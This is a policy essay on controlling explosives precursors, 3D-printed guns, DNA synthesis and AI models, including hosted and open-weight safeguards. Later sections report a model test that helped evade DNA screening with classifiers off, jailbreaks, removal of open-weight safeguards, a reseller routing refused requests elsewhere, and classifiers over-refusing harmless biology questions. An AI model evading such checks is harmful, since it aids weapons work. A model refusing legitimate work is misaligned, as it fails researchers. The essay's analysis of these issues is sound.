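Anders Behring Breivik killed eight people with a bomb in Oslo on 22 July 2011. He had posed as a farmer to buy the fertiliser for it. A licence for private buyers might not have stopped him, because farmers would have been exempt.

Norwegian customs had, however, given the security service a list of a few dozen people who had bought from a foreign chemical seller, including Breivik. The service did not follow it up before the attack. An official commission concluded in 2012 that the service could have become aware of him earlier, but did not find that this would have prevented the bombing.

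A determined buyer could evade the controls even in a country that required licences. Ahmed Hassan, whose bomb only partly exploded on a London Underground train at Parsons Green in 2017, bought an ingredient on Amazon with a voucher that his college had given him as a prize. Britain had required licences for three years by then, but the purchase did not lead the police to him.

False alarms make follow-up difficult. Suppose, with invented figures, that shops make 10 million sales of these products a year, five of them to would-be bombers. Staff report 80% of the bombers' purchases and only one in 10,000 of the others. The police receive four useful reports and about 1,000 useless ones. They can probably quickly check 1,000 people, but such a check may not reveal much about someone with no criminal record and a plausible business, as Breivik had.

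### Why rare attacks make measurement hard

In 2018, the National Academies had only early evidence to suggest that Europe's controls had reduced the amount of precursors on the market and made it easier for the authorities to investigate suspicious incidents. The controls had also caused some harm to businesses and users. A fall in the amount on the market mostly reflects lawful customers who stopped buying.

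The number of reports is not a much better measure. It rises when more people plan bombings, but also when shop staff get better training or become more nervous about being blamed. Counting attacks comes closer to what matters, but there are too few of them. The European Commission's *ProtectEU* (2026) reports 57 terrorist incidents in the EU in 2019, 120 in 2023 and 58 in 2024. These changes had little to do with chemicals, and bombings with homemade explosives are only a small part of the total.

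Precursor bombings are so rare that a rule's effect on them is hard to detect. Suppose a region averages ten a year and a new rule prevents a fifth of them. The number in any one year will vary by about three through chance. By a rough calculation, researchers would need around 35 years of records from before the rule and another 35 from after it to have an 80% chance of detecting the change with the usual statistical test. Over that time, ingredients, politics and policing would all have changed. The drug studies could detect effects within months because they counted thousands of hospital admissions.

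Officials could measure one part of the problem better with mystery shopping. Each year they would try to buy precursors from a random sample of shops and websites, and estimate how often sellers refuse and how often they report the attempt. This would test the reach condition directly, but it would not show how many would-be attackers gave up or found another weapon.

### Two bombings and a chatbot

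AI models are a new source of instructions for people who try to buy these materials. The clearest public cases are two American bombings in the first half of 2025, because investigators released some details of what the bombers asked AI models.

On 1 January 2025 Matthew Livelsberger, an army special forces soldier, shot himself in a rented Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas, and the vehicle exploded. Seven other people had minor injuries. The sheriff, Kevin McMahill, said Livelsberger had used ChatGPT to help plan the explosion, and that this was the first such case he knew of on American soil. OpenAI said its model had given information already available on the internet, along with warnings against harmful or illegal activity.

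If that is right, the uplift was probably small. Livelsberger could have found the same facts with a search engine, though perhaps more slowly, and he already had long military experience. His materials were consumer products that he could buy legally, and no public account mentions a seller who reported him.

On 17 May 2025 Guy Edward Bartkus set off a powerful bomb outside a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, killing himself and injuring four other people. Prosecutors charged Daniel Park with supplying chemicals to him. According to the criminal complaint, records from an AI chat application showed Bartkus asking about explosives. The complaint did not show that he had learned anything he couldn't have found elsewhere. Investigators said they had found a bomb recipe at Park's home, so the chatbot was at most one of several sources. Park died in custody before the evidence could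 be tested at trial.

The purchase records matter more in this case. Prosecutors said Park had bought and shipped the fertiliser chemical that the unfinished federal programme was supposed to control. Under the 2011 proposal, he would probably have had to register before buying it. He might still have passed, because the government would have checked him only against the terrorist watchlist, and nothing public suggests he was on it. But the seller would have had a record of him, and having to register might have deterred him.

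Later official statements are less specific. The European Commission said in February 2026 that people abuse generative AI to create instruction manuals for attacks, but it named no case. Even a record of an attacker's conversation with a chatbot doesn't establish uplift, because as chatbot use grows, more attackers will have used one, even if it didn't help them.

A licence or a reporting duty works the same way wherever the buyer learned the method. Better instructions could make these rules more valuable. If a licensing scheme stops half of the people who would otherwise carry out a bombing, it prevents one attack when there are two such people. If AI raises their number to four, it prevents two. Countries that already check buyers would get that benefit. In the United States, where a private buyer often faces no check, AI companies may sometimes be better placed than shops to notice a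 plan, though asking a question is weaker evidence of a plan than making a purchase.

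## Checks built into machines and services: 3D printers and DNA synthesis

Licences and reporting duties work best when the purchase itself looks unusual, but buying a 3D printer does not. Owners use 3D printers to make toys, spare parts and prosthetic limbs, and the same machine can make gun parts months after the sale, when no seller is there to notice. A built-in check acts at that later point, by having a general-purpose machine or service compare each job with a list of forbidden products and refuse anything that matches.

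Companies that make DNA to order have run checks like this for years, mostly by choice. In 2026 New York and California passed laws to put such checks into 3D printers, although neither state yet knows whether the technology will work.

### From files to parts to machines

American officials turned to printers after trying to control files and then parts. Bans on gun files came after people had copied them. Parts looked easier to control because someone has to manufacture and ship them. Licensed makers have to put a serial number on the frame or receiver, the part that legally counts as the gun. Kit companies got around this by selling almost-finished frames. Buyers completed them at home to make ghost guns, which are privately made firearms with no serial number.

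The kits removed most of the need for skill. In its 2025 decision on them, the Supreme Court mentioned a person who built a gun from one in 21 minutes, despite never having seen that kit before.

In 2022 the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) issued a rule for kits that buyers can readily convert into working guns. The Network for Public Health Law's *Bondi v. VanDerStok* explains that the rule requires sellers to have a federal licence, check buyers' backgrounds, record sales and make sure the guns carry serial numbers. Opponents sued, arguing that the Gun Control Act of 1968 does not cover unfinished weapons.

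On 26 March 2025 the Supreme Court upheld the rule. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote for seven of the nine justices that the Act covers at least some kits, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Upholds ATF “Ghost Gun” Regulation in Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025). He reasoned that people often call an unfinished object by the name of the finished one when its purpose is obvious. Kits that require more expertise or special tools may still fall outside the Act.

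The Court had decided only what the Act means, so the rule could still be challenged as unconstitutional. Reuters' *Biden-era ‘ghost guns’ restrictions are unconstitutional, US judge rules* (2026) reports that on 17 August 2026 Reed O'Connor, a federal judge in Texas, held that the rule violates the Second Amendment and is too vague. His order protects Defense Distributed and current or future members of the Second Amendment Foundation, according to TechSpot's *Judge says ATF cannot decide when a piece of 3D-printed plastic legally* (2026). Everyone else still has to follow the rule for now.

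### What the kit rule achieved

The rule followed a steep rise in ghost guns. *Some people are making guns with 3D printers* (Lieb, 2026) cites a Justice Department count of privately made guns that police recovered in crimes and submitted to federal authorities. The count rose from about 1,600 in 2017 to nearly 27,500 in 2023. It does not separate printed guns from guns built from kits.

The rise slowed around the time of the rule. The Supreme Court's opinion gives a figure of just over 19,000 for 2021, so recoveries grew by about 86% a year over the four years to 2021 and by about 20% a year over the next two. The slowdown is consistent with a successful rule, but growth usually slows once the numbers are large, and the rule took effect only in August 2022. Police also got better at recognising ghost guns and reporting them, which inflates the earlier growth. Kits sold before the rule can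 turn up as crime guns for years, so even an excellent rule would not have reduced recoveries quickly.

Ghost gun recoveries in California peaked in 2021 and then fell, according to the state's justice department. Los Angeles police alone recovered 1,921 in 2021, more than twice as many as the year before, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2047* (2026). The federal rule probably explains only part of the statewide decline, because it applied to the whole country and the national count was still rising in 2023. California also passed its own restrictions on kits and unfinished parts in 2022, and the state and several of its cities sued kit companies. Comparing states with and without their own restrictions would be more informative than either trend.

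Some people who could no longer buy a kit may have bought a printer instead. Everytown for Gun Safety, which campaigns for stricter gun laws, found that police recoveries of printed guns in a group of large cities rose by about 1,000% between 2020 and 2024, from a few dozen to a few hundred. Printed guns were still a small share of all guns recovered. Cheaper printers and better gun designs could also explain the rise, since both arrived over the same years.

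3D printers are harder to regulate than kits because they have so many other uses. A background check for everyone who wants to print a toy would be hard to justify, so New York and California focused on building checks into the printers instead of screening buyers.

### New York and California

New York enacted its law on 27 May 2026 as part of the state budget, according to LegiScan's *NY S09005* (2026). Once the ban starts, nobody may sell or deliver a 3D printer in the state unless it has "blocking technology", which stops a job from starting until an algorithm has checked the file and found that it would not produce a gun or an illegal gun part. New York State Senate's *Firearm prevention technology requirements for three-dimensional printers* (2026) contains the definitions, which also cover computer-controlled milling machines that cut a shape out of a block of material.

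California's governor signed Assembly Bill 2047 on 26 September 2026. GovBuddy's *AB 2047* (2026) reproduces the final text, which differs so much from earlier versions that many descriptions of the bill are now wrong. The table compares the two laws as enacted.

| | New York | California |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the standard | State officials, on the advice of an expert working group | The state's justice department, after ASTM International publishes an industry standard |
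| When the sales ban starts | One year after the state issues its rules, probably in 2029 | One year after the department issues its guidance or regulations |
| If the technology isn't feasible | No rules until the working group decides that it is | No ban, and the department can stop looking for a standard after 1 July 2029 |
| Penalties | Lawsuits by the attorney general or anyone harmed, and $5,000 per product for gun-industry members | None stated |
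| Exceptions | Buyers with both a state gunsmith licence and a federal firearms licence, after written approval | Printers used only to make props for entertainment, plus any exceptions the department adds |

New York's ban would start in about three years if everybody uses all the time allowed. The state has 90 days to convene the working group, the group has a year to make recommendations, officials then have nine months to write rules, and the ban follows a year later. Under New York State Senate's *Three-dimensional printers* (2026), only gun-industry members would face the $5,000 penalty. An ordinary electronics shop probably doesn't count as a member, so it would risk only a court order and claims for damages.

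In California, the decision now belongs to ASTM International, a private organisation that writes technical standards for industry. By July 2027, and every three months after that, the state justice department must check whether ASTM has published a standard for blocking technology. If ASTM has published one that shows the technology is feasible, the department has two years to issue its own requirements. A standard published just before the cut-off in July 2029 could lead to a ban as late as mid-2032.

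The version the Senate Judiciary Committee considered in June was much tougher. The state would have written the standard itself by September 2028 and banned printers that did not meet it from December 2029, with civil penalties of up to $25,000 per violation. Disabling a printer's check in order to make guns would have been a crime. CalMatters' *AB 2047* (2026) shows the bill's successive versions and how these provisions were dropped. Selling a printer without the check would still be unlawful, and prosecutors could perhaps use California's general law against unlawful business practices, but the act itself does little to deter sellers.

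The amendments made the law broader in one respect. Fabbaloo's *California’s AB 2047 3D Printer Bill Is Weakened* (2026) points out that they also removed exemptions for industrial printers and for the private resale of older machines. Read literally, the final text would make it unlawful to sell a used printer that lacks the check, though the department could add an exception.

Fabbaloo, a trade site that opposes the law, suspects that legislators wanted to vote for gun control while leaving someone else to reject an unworkable idea. In a later article, *California AB 2047 3D Printer Bill Passes Legislature, Awaits Governor's Decision*, Stevenson (2026) thinks ASTM is very unlikely to publish a standard and that, without one, nothing will happen. The approach can also be defended, because engineers are better judges than legislators of whether a detector works, and both states have avoided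 ordering companies to install something that may not exist. But the companies that would have to pay for the check can take part in writing ASTM's standards, and under California's law they could defeat the ban by doing nothing.

### Can a printer recognise a gun?

Supporters think most of the technology is ready. The printer or its software would compare the shape and dimensions of each design with a library of known gun parts and reject close matches. An employee of Physna, a company that sells this kind of geometric search, told Lieb that it is mature and ready to apply. Everytown, which sponsored the California bill, says the technology to block these print jobs already exists. Manhattan District Attorney Alvin Bragg said it could be a "complete game changer", according to ABC7 New York's *New law for New York aims to stop 3D printed ghost guns* (2026).

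Colour photocopiers are a precedent, since many refuse to copy banknotes. Central banks made that fairly easy by printing a pattern on the notes for machines to detect. All notes of one kind are also identical, and hardly anyone has a lawful reason to copy one at full size. Gun designers, by contrast, have no wish to make their designs easy to detect, and they revise them constantly.

New York law lets the state keep a library of gun files, including scans of guns that police have seized, and share it with printer companies. The library has to stay current to be useful. A leak would release an organised collection of the files the state wants out of circulation, so the law requires safeguards against leaks and forbids anyone with access from passing the contents on.

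Even with a current library, a check cannot determine what a part is for. A gun barrel is a tube, and a film prop may have the same outline as a weapon. Rory Mir of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told Lieb that a check could block harmless pipes, or a wall hook that resembles a part for converting a gun to automatic fire. A stricter check will miss fewer gun parts but block more pipes and hooks.

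Privacy depends on where the comparison takes place. If the printer sends each design to a company's servers, as Fabbaloo expects, an inventor has to show unpatented work to a stranger before printing it. A check inside the printer would avoid that, but the printer would need enough computing power and regular updates. Barros Farrar also worries, in *“Blueprint Blocking” is New York’s New Battleground Against Ghost Guns*, that governments or companies could later use the same system against other things, such as protest symbols or cheap copies of spare parts. Neither state has proposed this, but the worry is reasonable because adding an entry to a list is much easier than building the system.

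The more basic objection is that the check runs on a machine that belongs to the person it is meant to stop. Bill Decker, who chairs the Association of 3D Printing, told Lieb that his group supports the legislation but that "it's not going to work", because criminals will alter their designs or print elsewhere. Decker estimates that there are more than three million printers in the world, and neither law requires anyone to add a check to a printer they already own. Some hobbyists build printers from general-purpose parts and run software that volunteers write and anyone can change, so they can remove a manufacturer's check whenever they want. The June version of the California bill would have let manufacturers comply by making a printer accept jobs only from approved software. That would have made the check harder to avoid, but it would also have ended owners' freedom to modify their printers,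 which was the reason many bought them.

These objections apply most to skilled and determined people, but other people print guns too. *LEADING THE WAY* (2026), a press release from the Everytown-allied group Moms Demand Action, lists recent California cases, including an 18-year-old in San Jose who had 27 finished or nearly finished printed guns in a bedroom. A teenager with an ordinary printer and a downloaded file might well give up if the printer blocked the job. Barros Farrar says supporters are betting that a little friction will discourage most people. The limits on cold tablets give this idea some support, because they reduced the number of small methamphetamine laboratories. But nobody has tested it on printers, and one skilled seller can supply many people who gave up on printing their own guns.

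### Why a small error rate blocks many lawful prints

Gun parts are probably a tiny share of what people print, so most of the jobs refused by even an accurate check would be lawful. Suppose, with invented figures, that people in a state print 10 million objects a year, including 1,000 gun parts, and that the check catches 95% of the gun parts and wrongly refuses one lawful object in 200. It would stop 950 gun parts and about 50,000 lawful prints, so about 98% of its refusals would be wrong. For half of the refusals to be correct, it could wrongly refuse only about one lawful print in 10,500.

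The check can still be worthwhile, because a wrongly refused print usually does much less harm than a gun. Under Anderljung and Hazell's formula, it is worthwhile if the harm from the average printed gun part is more than about 53 times the benefit of the average lawful print. Many people would accept that the ratio is that high, since so many prints are toys and ornaments.

The calculation assumes that no one the check stops finds another way to print the part. If nine out of ten do, the check prevents only 95 gun parts while burdening lawful users just as much, so the harm has to be about 530 times the good. What refused users do next therefore matters as much as the error rate, and it is much harder to measure in a laboratory.

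The errors would also be spread unevenly. Someone who prints only chess pieces might never see a refusal, while someone who makes pipe fittings or film props could see one every week. The June version would have required the state to set acceptable rates for both kinds of error, but the final text leaves that to whoever writes the standard.

### Screening orders for DNA

DNA companies also have to recognize dangerous orders, but unlike makers of 3D printers, they run the machines themselves. A biologist who needs a particular stretch of DNA usually sends the sequence to a specialist company, which makes the molecule and mails it back. A few of the sequences customers could order belong to dangerous viruses or toxins. Anthropic's test of whether its models could help people recover a virus started with synthetic DNA, so these companies could be a chokepoint wherever the customer's instructions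 came from.

The company's software compares the order with databases of dangerous sequences. If it finds a match, a trained employee reviews the order and checks whether the customer is a real laboratory with a reason to work on the organism. The company can ask questions, refuse the order or tell the authorities. After a false match, a legitimate customer has to talk to the company and perhaps wait a day or two, whereas a false match on a 3D printer would simply block the owner's print. The company also needs the customer's name, payment details and delivery address, which an investigator can use later.

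DNA synthesis companies began screening orders with little legal pressure. In 2006 The Guardian showed how weak the controls were by having a short, altered piece of smallpox DNA delivered to a home address. Several large producers formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium in 2009 and agreed to screen both sequences and customers. The consortium has said that its members account for about 80% of the world's gene synthesis capacity. In 2010 the US government issued voluntary guidance recommending much the same screening.

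A voluntary system puts careful companies at a disadvantage, because they pay for software and biologists and lose time on orders that a competitor would fill without questions. It also leaves out the careless suppliers that a would-be attacker would look for, and an attacker needs only one. If the consortium's estimate is right, companies outside the consortium hold a fifth of the capacity.

Governments have been slow to make screening compulsory. In 2024 the White House published a framework that would require federally funded researchers to buy from companies that screen. This used the government's power as a customer and needed no new law. In May 2025 an executive order paused funding for dangerous gain-of-function research and gave officials 90 days to revise or replace the framework. They missed that deadline, and no replacement seems to be in force. In early 2026 Senators Tom Cotton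 and Amy Klobuchar introduced a bill that would direct the Commerce Department to require screening.

Britain published voluntary guidance in October 2024 asking companies to screen orders and customers. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would make screening compulsory. As of early December 2026, neither the Senate bill nor the European proposal seems to have become law.

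### How well DNA screening works

Tests of screening have given mixed results. In 2023 researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, with the FBI's knowledge, placed disguised orders for fragments of a dangerous virus with 38 companies, and 36 filled them. That is a poor result for a system people often cite as a model. It is a little less alarming than it sounds, because the fragments were harmless as sent and the orders came from a real biosecurity organisation, which some companies may have accepted as a legitimate customer. The result still matters because the test covered the whole process, including the check on the customer.

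A team led by Microsoft tested the software alone and published the results in Science in October 2025. The researchers used AI to redesign toxins and other proteins of concern, then ran the new sequences through several companies' screening tools, some of which missed many of them. The researchers told the developers before publishing, and after an update the tools caught an average of about 97% of the designs that looked most likely to work. Nobody made the proteins, so it isn't known how many would have been harmful.

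Screening tools share the weakness of drug precursor lists, since AI could help someone find a version that isn't on the list. But the update also shows that checks are easier to change inside a service. DNA synthesis companies could install the new software and apply it to the next order from every customer, whereas a printer company would have to persuade millions of owners to accept an update.

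DNA companies may lose some of that advantage as the machines get smaller. Several manufacturers sell benchtop synthesisers, which let a laboratory make its own short pieces of DNA. Since 2023, American guidance has asked these manufacturers to check who buys a machine and to build screening into it. A benchtop machine shares some of a 3D printer's problems, because it sits in the customer's building and nobody at the manufacturer reads the order. It is still easier to control than a home printer, because it costs far more, has far fewer buyers and uses chemicals that its owner has to keep buying.

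### What makes a built-in check hold

Whether a built-in check works probably depends most on who holds the machine. A company that makes DNA can review a suspicious order, update its software overnight and keep a record of who asked for what. A printer's owner controls the machine and can keep trying in private to get around the check. Better detection would therefore help DNA companies more than printer companies. A printer check that catches 95% of gun files achieves little if most of the people it catches can turn it off.

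The check also has to cover nearly every supplier, which is hard to achieve with a voluntary scheme. A law can cover the remaining suppliers within one country, but it has less effect on foreign suppliers unless large customers refuse to buy from anyone who doesn't screen. This is why the abandoned American framework was promising.

The example of photocopiers that refuse to copy banknotes suggests that a check can keep working on a machine its owner controls if the forbidden product is very easy to recognise and most offenders are casual. Few products other than banknotes carry a mark intended for machines to detect. When recognition is uncertain, someone has to sort out the mistakes. That is practical for a DNA order, which takes days to make, but it would be much harder for a printer owner waiting to make a pipe fitting.

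AI models come as hosted services, where a refusal is a check inside the service, and as downloads, where it is a check on a machine that somebody else owns.

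## Hosted and downloadable AI models as objects of control

Governments regulate documents, teachers, machines and shops differently. An AI model resembles all four to some extent. The most important likeness depends on whether the model stays on its provider's computers or anyone can download it.

### Document, teacher, machine or shop?

Hosted and open-weight models can both teach users. The provider of a hosted model decides what it may teach, while each user of an open-weight model makes that decision for themselves.

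Because every request to a hosted model goes to its provider, the provider can also do what a shopkeeper can: ask customers who they are, refuse to serve them, keep a record of their earlier requests and call the police. But a shopkeeper deals with a few people at a time, while a large provider has hundreds of millions of customers and must leave almost every decision to software.

An open-weight model is as easy to copy as a gun file, but a large one is hard to run. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to TechInformed. Even at half a byte per parameter, it would need about 1.4 terabytes of memory, far more than a home computer has. Most people who use it will therefore rent access from a company that runs it for them. Like a shop, that company could screen requests if it chose to or if a law required it. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on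 The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* covers mistakes by distributors as well as by developers and governments. People can run smaller open-weight models on a single computer with no company involved, much as they can use a 3D printer at home.

### What a provider can do

Providers start with refusal training, which teaches the model to decline certain requests. They add classifiers, smaller AI systems that read requests and answers and block those that look dangerous. Anthropic's 2025 plan for its more capable models combined classifiers that act immediately with more powerful ones that search for abuse afterwards, and it exempted some users from the blocking. By February 2026 Anthropic also listed access controls, rewards for outsiders who report weaknesses, and a team that investigates organised misuse. Providers use several controls because determined users sometimes get past any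 one of them.

SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) shows why it helps to have more than one safeguard. SecureBio tested versions of OpenAI's newest model with different safeguards switched off. One test asked the model to help get hazardous DNA orders past screening software. With every safeguard removed, it scored 69.8%. An early version with only the classifiers switched off refused just 2.1% of these requests, although earlier models had refused all of them in the same condition. Versions with the full safeguards had refused every time, so the classifiers had masked a failure of refusal training. SecureBio reported the problem on 30 October, and before the public release on 17 November, OpenAI supplied a version that refused every request.

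Developers have mostly added safeguards before they were sure they needed them. In July 2025 OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as highly capable in biology and chemistry, which triggered extra protections, though it acknowledged having no definitive evidence of the danger. The evidence on capability is stronger now. GPT-6.2 Astra correctly answered about 61% of the questions on a difficult virology test, compared with 21.6% for the typical expert. What this score means in practice is uncertain because recent laboratory trials are lacking.

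OpenAI decided in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cyber security in its safety framework, the first of its models to do so. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) explains that, with suitable tools, the model can find unknown flaws in several well-protected systems and exploit them without a person directing each step. OpenAI responded with stricter isolation, closer monitoring and encryption of the model's saved copies. OpenAI says it also trained the model to refuse harmful requests more reliably and at first limited advanced cyber work to a group of testers.

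According to Anthropic, its classifiers for Claude Fable 5 sort cyber requests into four groups. They are meant to block prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, and high-risk work, such as breaking into a network, even though security professionals do this every day with the owner's permission. They are meant to allow many low-risk requests and all benign ones, such as fixing a known flaw. But Anthropic deliberately adds a "safety margin" that blocks some harmless requests in order to catch more of the dangerous ones.

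One rule in this scheme applies the substitute condition. Fable 5 should refuse to find a software flaw if other widely available models couldn't find it, but not if they could. Anthropic's draft scale for rating jailbreaks follows the same principle. A jailbreak that got a model to discover the Log4Shell flaw would have rated as serious in December 2021, before any other tool could find it. The same jailbreak would rate zero today, because every scanner detects that flaw. The provider therefore has to keep revising what its model refuses as other models improve.

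### Harmless questions that models refuse

When Anthropic launched Fable 5, its classifier blocked almost all biology questions. Blocked questions went to a less capable model (Opus 5 at the time of the later update), so users still got an answer, though probably a worse one. Blocking a legitimate question by mistake therefore does much less harm than a flat refusal would, but an offender who triggers the classifier also still gets some help.

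Someone using the name seconds0 put 120 harmless academic multiple-choice questions to Fable 5 in June 2026, and the classifier blocked 43 of them (36%). An older Claude model answered all 120. The classifier blocked every question on high-school biology but only 73% of those on virology, and none on mathematics or philosophy. The test was small, its author is unknown, and it included an unusual number of biology questions, so the 36% rate is a poor guide to how often ordinary users had harmless questions blocked. But a classifier that blocks harmless questions on high-school biology more often than those on virology is clearly poorly targeted.

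In August, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reported that a retrained classifier had cut these switches to a weaker model by about 85%. The figure covers correct switches as well as mistaken ones, so it isn't an error rate. Most of the improvement was for patients, students and clinicians. Fable 5 still passed questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design to the weaker model, and Anthropic acknowledged that this made it unusable for professional biology and drug development.

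The people who need the most detailed answers therefore bear most of the burden. In *Asking open models about molecular biology* (bede.im, 2026), the researchers Bede Constantinides and Joshua Quick describe asking AI models how a soap-like plant compound breaks open human cells in patient samples, a step that helps laboratories detect the remaining microbes. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds, but four open-weight models answered. Quick, an expert on the method, scored the two best answers at 85%, above the 75% he gave Opus 5, and one of those two answers cost five cents.

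That was a single question with one judge, who apparently knew which model wrote each answer. It also provides no evidence about dangerous tasks. It does show that a mistaken refusal may achieve little when a good substitute is available, since the only lasting effect was to send two scientists elsewhere. OpenAI also admits that its standard safeguards cause "high friction" for some researchers with beneficial projects. There is some room to reduce both kinds of error at once, and OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra handles unsafe requests better than its predecessor while refusing fewer harmless ones.

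### Wider access for verified researchers

A provider can find out who a user is instead of guessing their purpose from one question. This resembles a licence for explosives precursors, except that a company decides who qualifies. OpenAI offers less restricted biology models to selected institutions after considering factors such as their biosafety and security controls. The contract for its OpenAI Trusted Access Biology Program requires customers to vouch for the information on their application form. This gives the company a legal claim against customers who lie, but doesn't help it detect false information.

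These programmes grew quickly in 2026. In April, OpenAI released a life-sciences model to selected business customers only (Axios, *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research*, 2026). In May, it added a scheme for developers of biological defences (Buntz, *OpenAI launches Rosalind Biodefense, offers federal agencies early access*, 2026). Through its Life Sciences Verification Program, Anthropic gives professionals access to several of its models with looser biology safeguards. It was also working with the US government on giving life scientists access to its most capable class of models, and had enrolled the first participants by August.

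Fortune (2026) reports that the first users given GPT-6 Astra's full cyber security abilities included the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure. OpenAI would not name them, so outsiders can't check its choices. It also sees defensive cyber security as an important source of revenue, which gives it a financial interest in whom it decides to trust, though that doesn't make its choices wrong.

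Verification improves targeting only if dangerous users are less likely to pass than legitimate ones. It should keep out most lone attackers, who have no laboratory or employer to vouch for them. It also keeps out independent researchers and burdens small laboratories without a compliance office. It works poorly against a state programme, whose scientists have real credentials.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) shows how hard these judgments are. It describes five cases of biological research that could have supported weapons development, all by people using Claude in places where Anthropic doesn't offer it. Anthropic stresses that the users were working scientists and doesn't claim that any of them meant harm. In two cases, classifiers blocked the riskiest requests or confined the researcher to weak models. In the other three, the work went ahead largely unhindered,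 because Anthropic had designed the classifiers mainly to stop novices from making known weapons.

Anthropic concludes that no classifier can reliably infer intent from such technical work, and that trusted-user programmes are the only safe way to offer the most advanced biology capabilities. The first claim is persuasive. But a trusted-user programme would need more than an identity check, which would only have confirmed that these people were scientists. The provider would also have to judge their institutions and governments, which companies are not obviously good at.

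### What monitoring finds

The same cases show that a provider can learn far more about its users by monitoring its service than a shop can learn about the readers of a textbook it sells. Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to state institutions it considered adversarial and found about 35 separate research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, but some could also have served military purposes.

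Acting on the information is harder, because a banned user can open another account or switch to another company's model. In May 2026 Anthropic banned a platform that resold Claude to dozens of life scientists, after a classifier had blocked a request about making a virus more transmissible. The operator was back within days, and then changed the service so that requests Claude would refuse went to more permissive models from other companies.

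Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, points out that Anthropic acted voluntarily and that the law provided no safeguard if it hadn't. A competitor could have found the same activity and kept quiet, or never looked for it.

Monitoring also requires the provider to keep what people write. Mishcon de Reya, a law firm, notes that Anthropic stores requests to Fable for 30 days to detect misuse. A hospital or a lawyer with a duty of confidentiality may be unable to accept that. The provider stores everyone's conversations, although only a tiny number will ever interest an investigator.

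### When should a company report a user?

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people and injured about 25 in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, according to the police. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reports that OpenAI had banned the suspect's ChatGPT account the previous June, after its systems detected possible support for violence. The company did not tell the police. Some employees had read the messages as a sign of real danger and urged it to do so, according to CIPPIC, a Canadian internet law clinic.

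OpenAI had not broken any reporting law. *Closing the Reporting Gap* (2026) explains that Canadian and American law allow a company to give personal information to officials in an emergency but do not require it to. By contrast, a European shop that turns away a suspicious buyer of an explosives precursor must report the attempt within 24 hours.

Canadian politicians reacted quickly. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, said it looked as if OpenAI could have prevented the killings, and he backed a national threshold for reporting (Lethbridge Herald, 2026). The federal minister responsible for AI, Evan Solomon, said all options were open. By the end of the month, OpenAI had said that under its newer rules it would have sent the messages to the police (Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, *OpenAI says recent policy changes would have flagged Tumbler Ridge shooter’s messages*, 2026).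 Its chief executive, Sam Altman, later apologised.

A rule that catches a well-known case is easy to write. It matters just as much how many other people would be reported to the police under it, and how many of them were writing a novel, venting anger or asking for help.

*Should AI Companies Be Compelled to Report Violent Threats?*, from the Canadian think tank CIGI, argues against a legal duty to report. A company that faced penalties for not reporting would report anything ambiguous, and the police would have to sort through it. The company also lacks context. In Tumbler Ridge, the police already knew about the suspect's mental-health crises and the guns in the home, while OpenAI had only the conversations.

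That last fact can also support reporting, because neither side had the whole picture. Suppose, with invented figures, that the odds of a random user committing such an attack are one in 10 million. An alarming conversation raises the odds 1,000-fold, but only to one in 10,000. If police records independently raise them another 100-fold, they reach one in 100. Ninety-nine out of 100 such people would still be harmless, but the police could visit them all. Reports are most useful when the police can check them quickly against what they already know and don't treat them as proof.

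The privacy objection is that people tell chatbots things they would tell almost nobody else. If they expect a visit from the police, some will stop asking for help, including people whom a calm answer might have dissuaded from violence. Experts who spoke to BetaKit for *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy* urged the government to be careful for similar reasons. Geist (2026), a Canadian law professor, would first require companies to publish their standards for reporting users to the police and how many reports they make. The government could then set common standards if the companies' own were too strict.

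Geist's order of work seems right, because nobody can choose a sensible threshold without knowing how many people it would affect. But publishing totals wouldn't have helped in Tumbler Ridge. A narrow duty to report specific and credible threats to life would be easier to justify than a general duty to report violent talk, though it might not have covered messages that OpenAI's staff disagreed about. Neither duty would apply to someone who runs a model at home.

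### Releases that nobody can recall

A provider that finds a fault in a hosted model can replace the faulty version for every user at once. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a corrected version, but nobody has to install it. Anderljung and Hazell, in *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse*, note that nobody can undo an open release, even if severe harm follows, and that users can remove the model's safeguards or restore abilities that the developer took out.

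Refusal training is stored as values in the model's file, so someone with the file can train it away. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found that the model resisted public jailbreaks fairly well. But CAISI treats its results as a minimum for how easily people could misuse the model, because those who run it on their own computers can remove the safeguards.

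Filtering a model's training data holds up better after release than refusal training does, though further training can undo its effects too. A licence can forbid harmful uses, but it mainly deters people and companies with something to lose in court.

The last good opportunity for control is therefore before the weights are released, and it can be short. Moonshot offered Kimi K3 as a hosted service on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. British and American government evaluators published their first findings on 23 July. A worrying result could have changed who got the model only in the few days that remained, and only if Moonshot had chosen to act on it.

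### What tests of open-weight models found

Before releasing its gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI tested how dangerous it could make them. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* describes how the company's researchers trained gpt-oss further on biological-threat tasks and hacking challenges. The resulting model still did worse than OpenAI's o3, a hosted model that the company had rated below its "High" danger level. Compared with other open-weight models, this version of gpt-oss might have added slightly to what people could do in biology.

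This is the right kind of test for an open release because it measures the model a capable offender could make from the file. But OpenAI compared gpt-oss partly with models others had already released, and that baseline can obscure growth in total risk.

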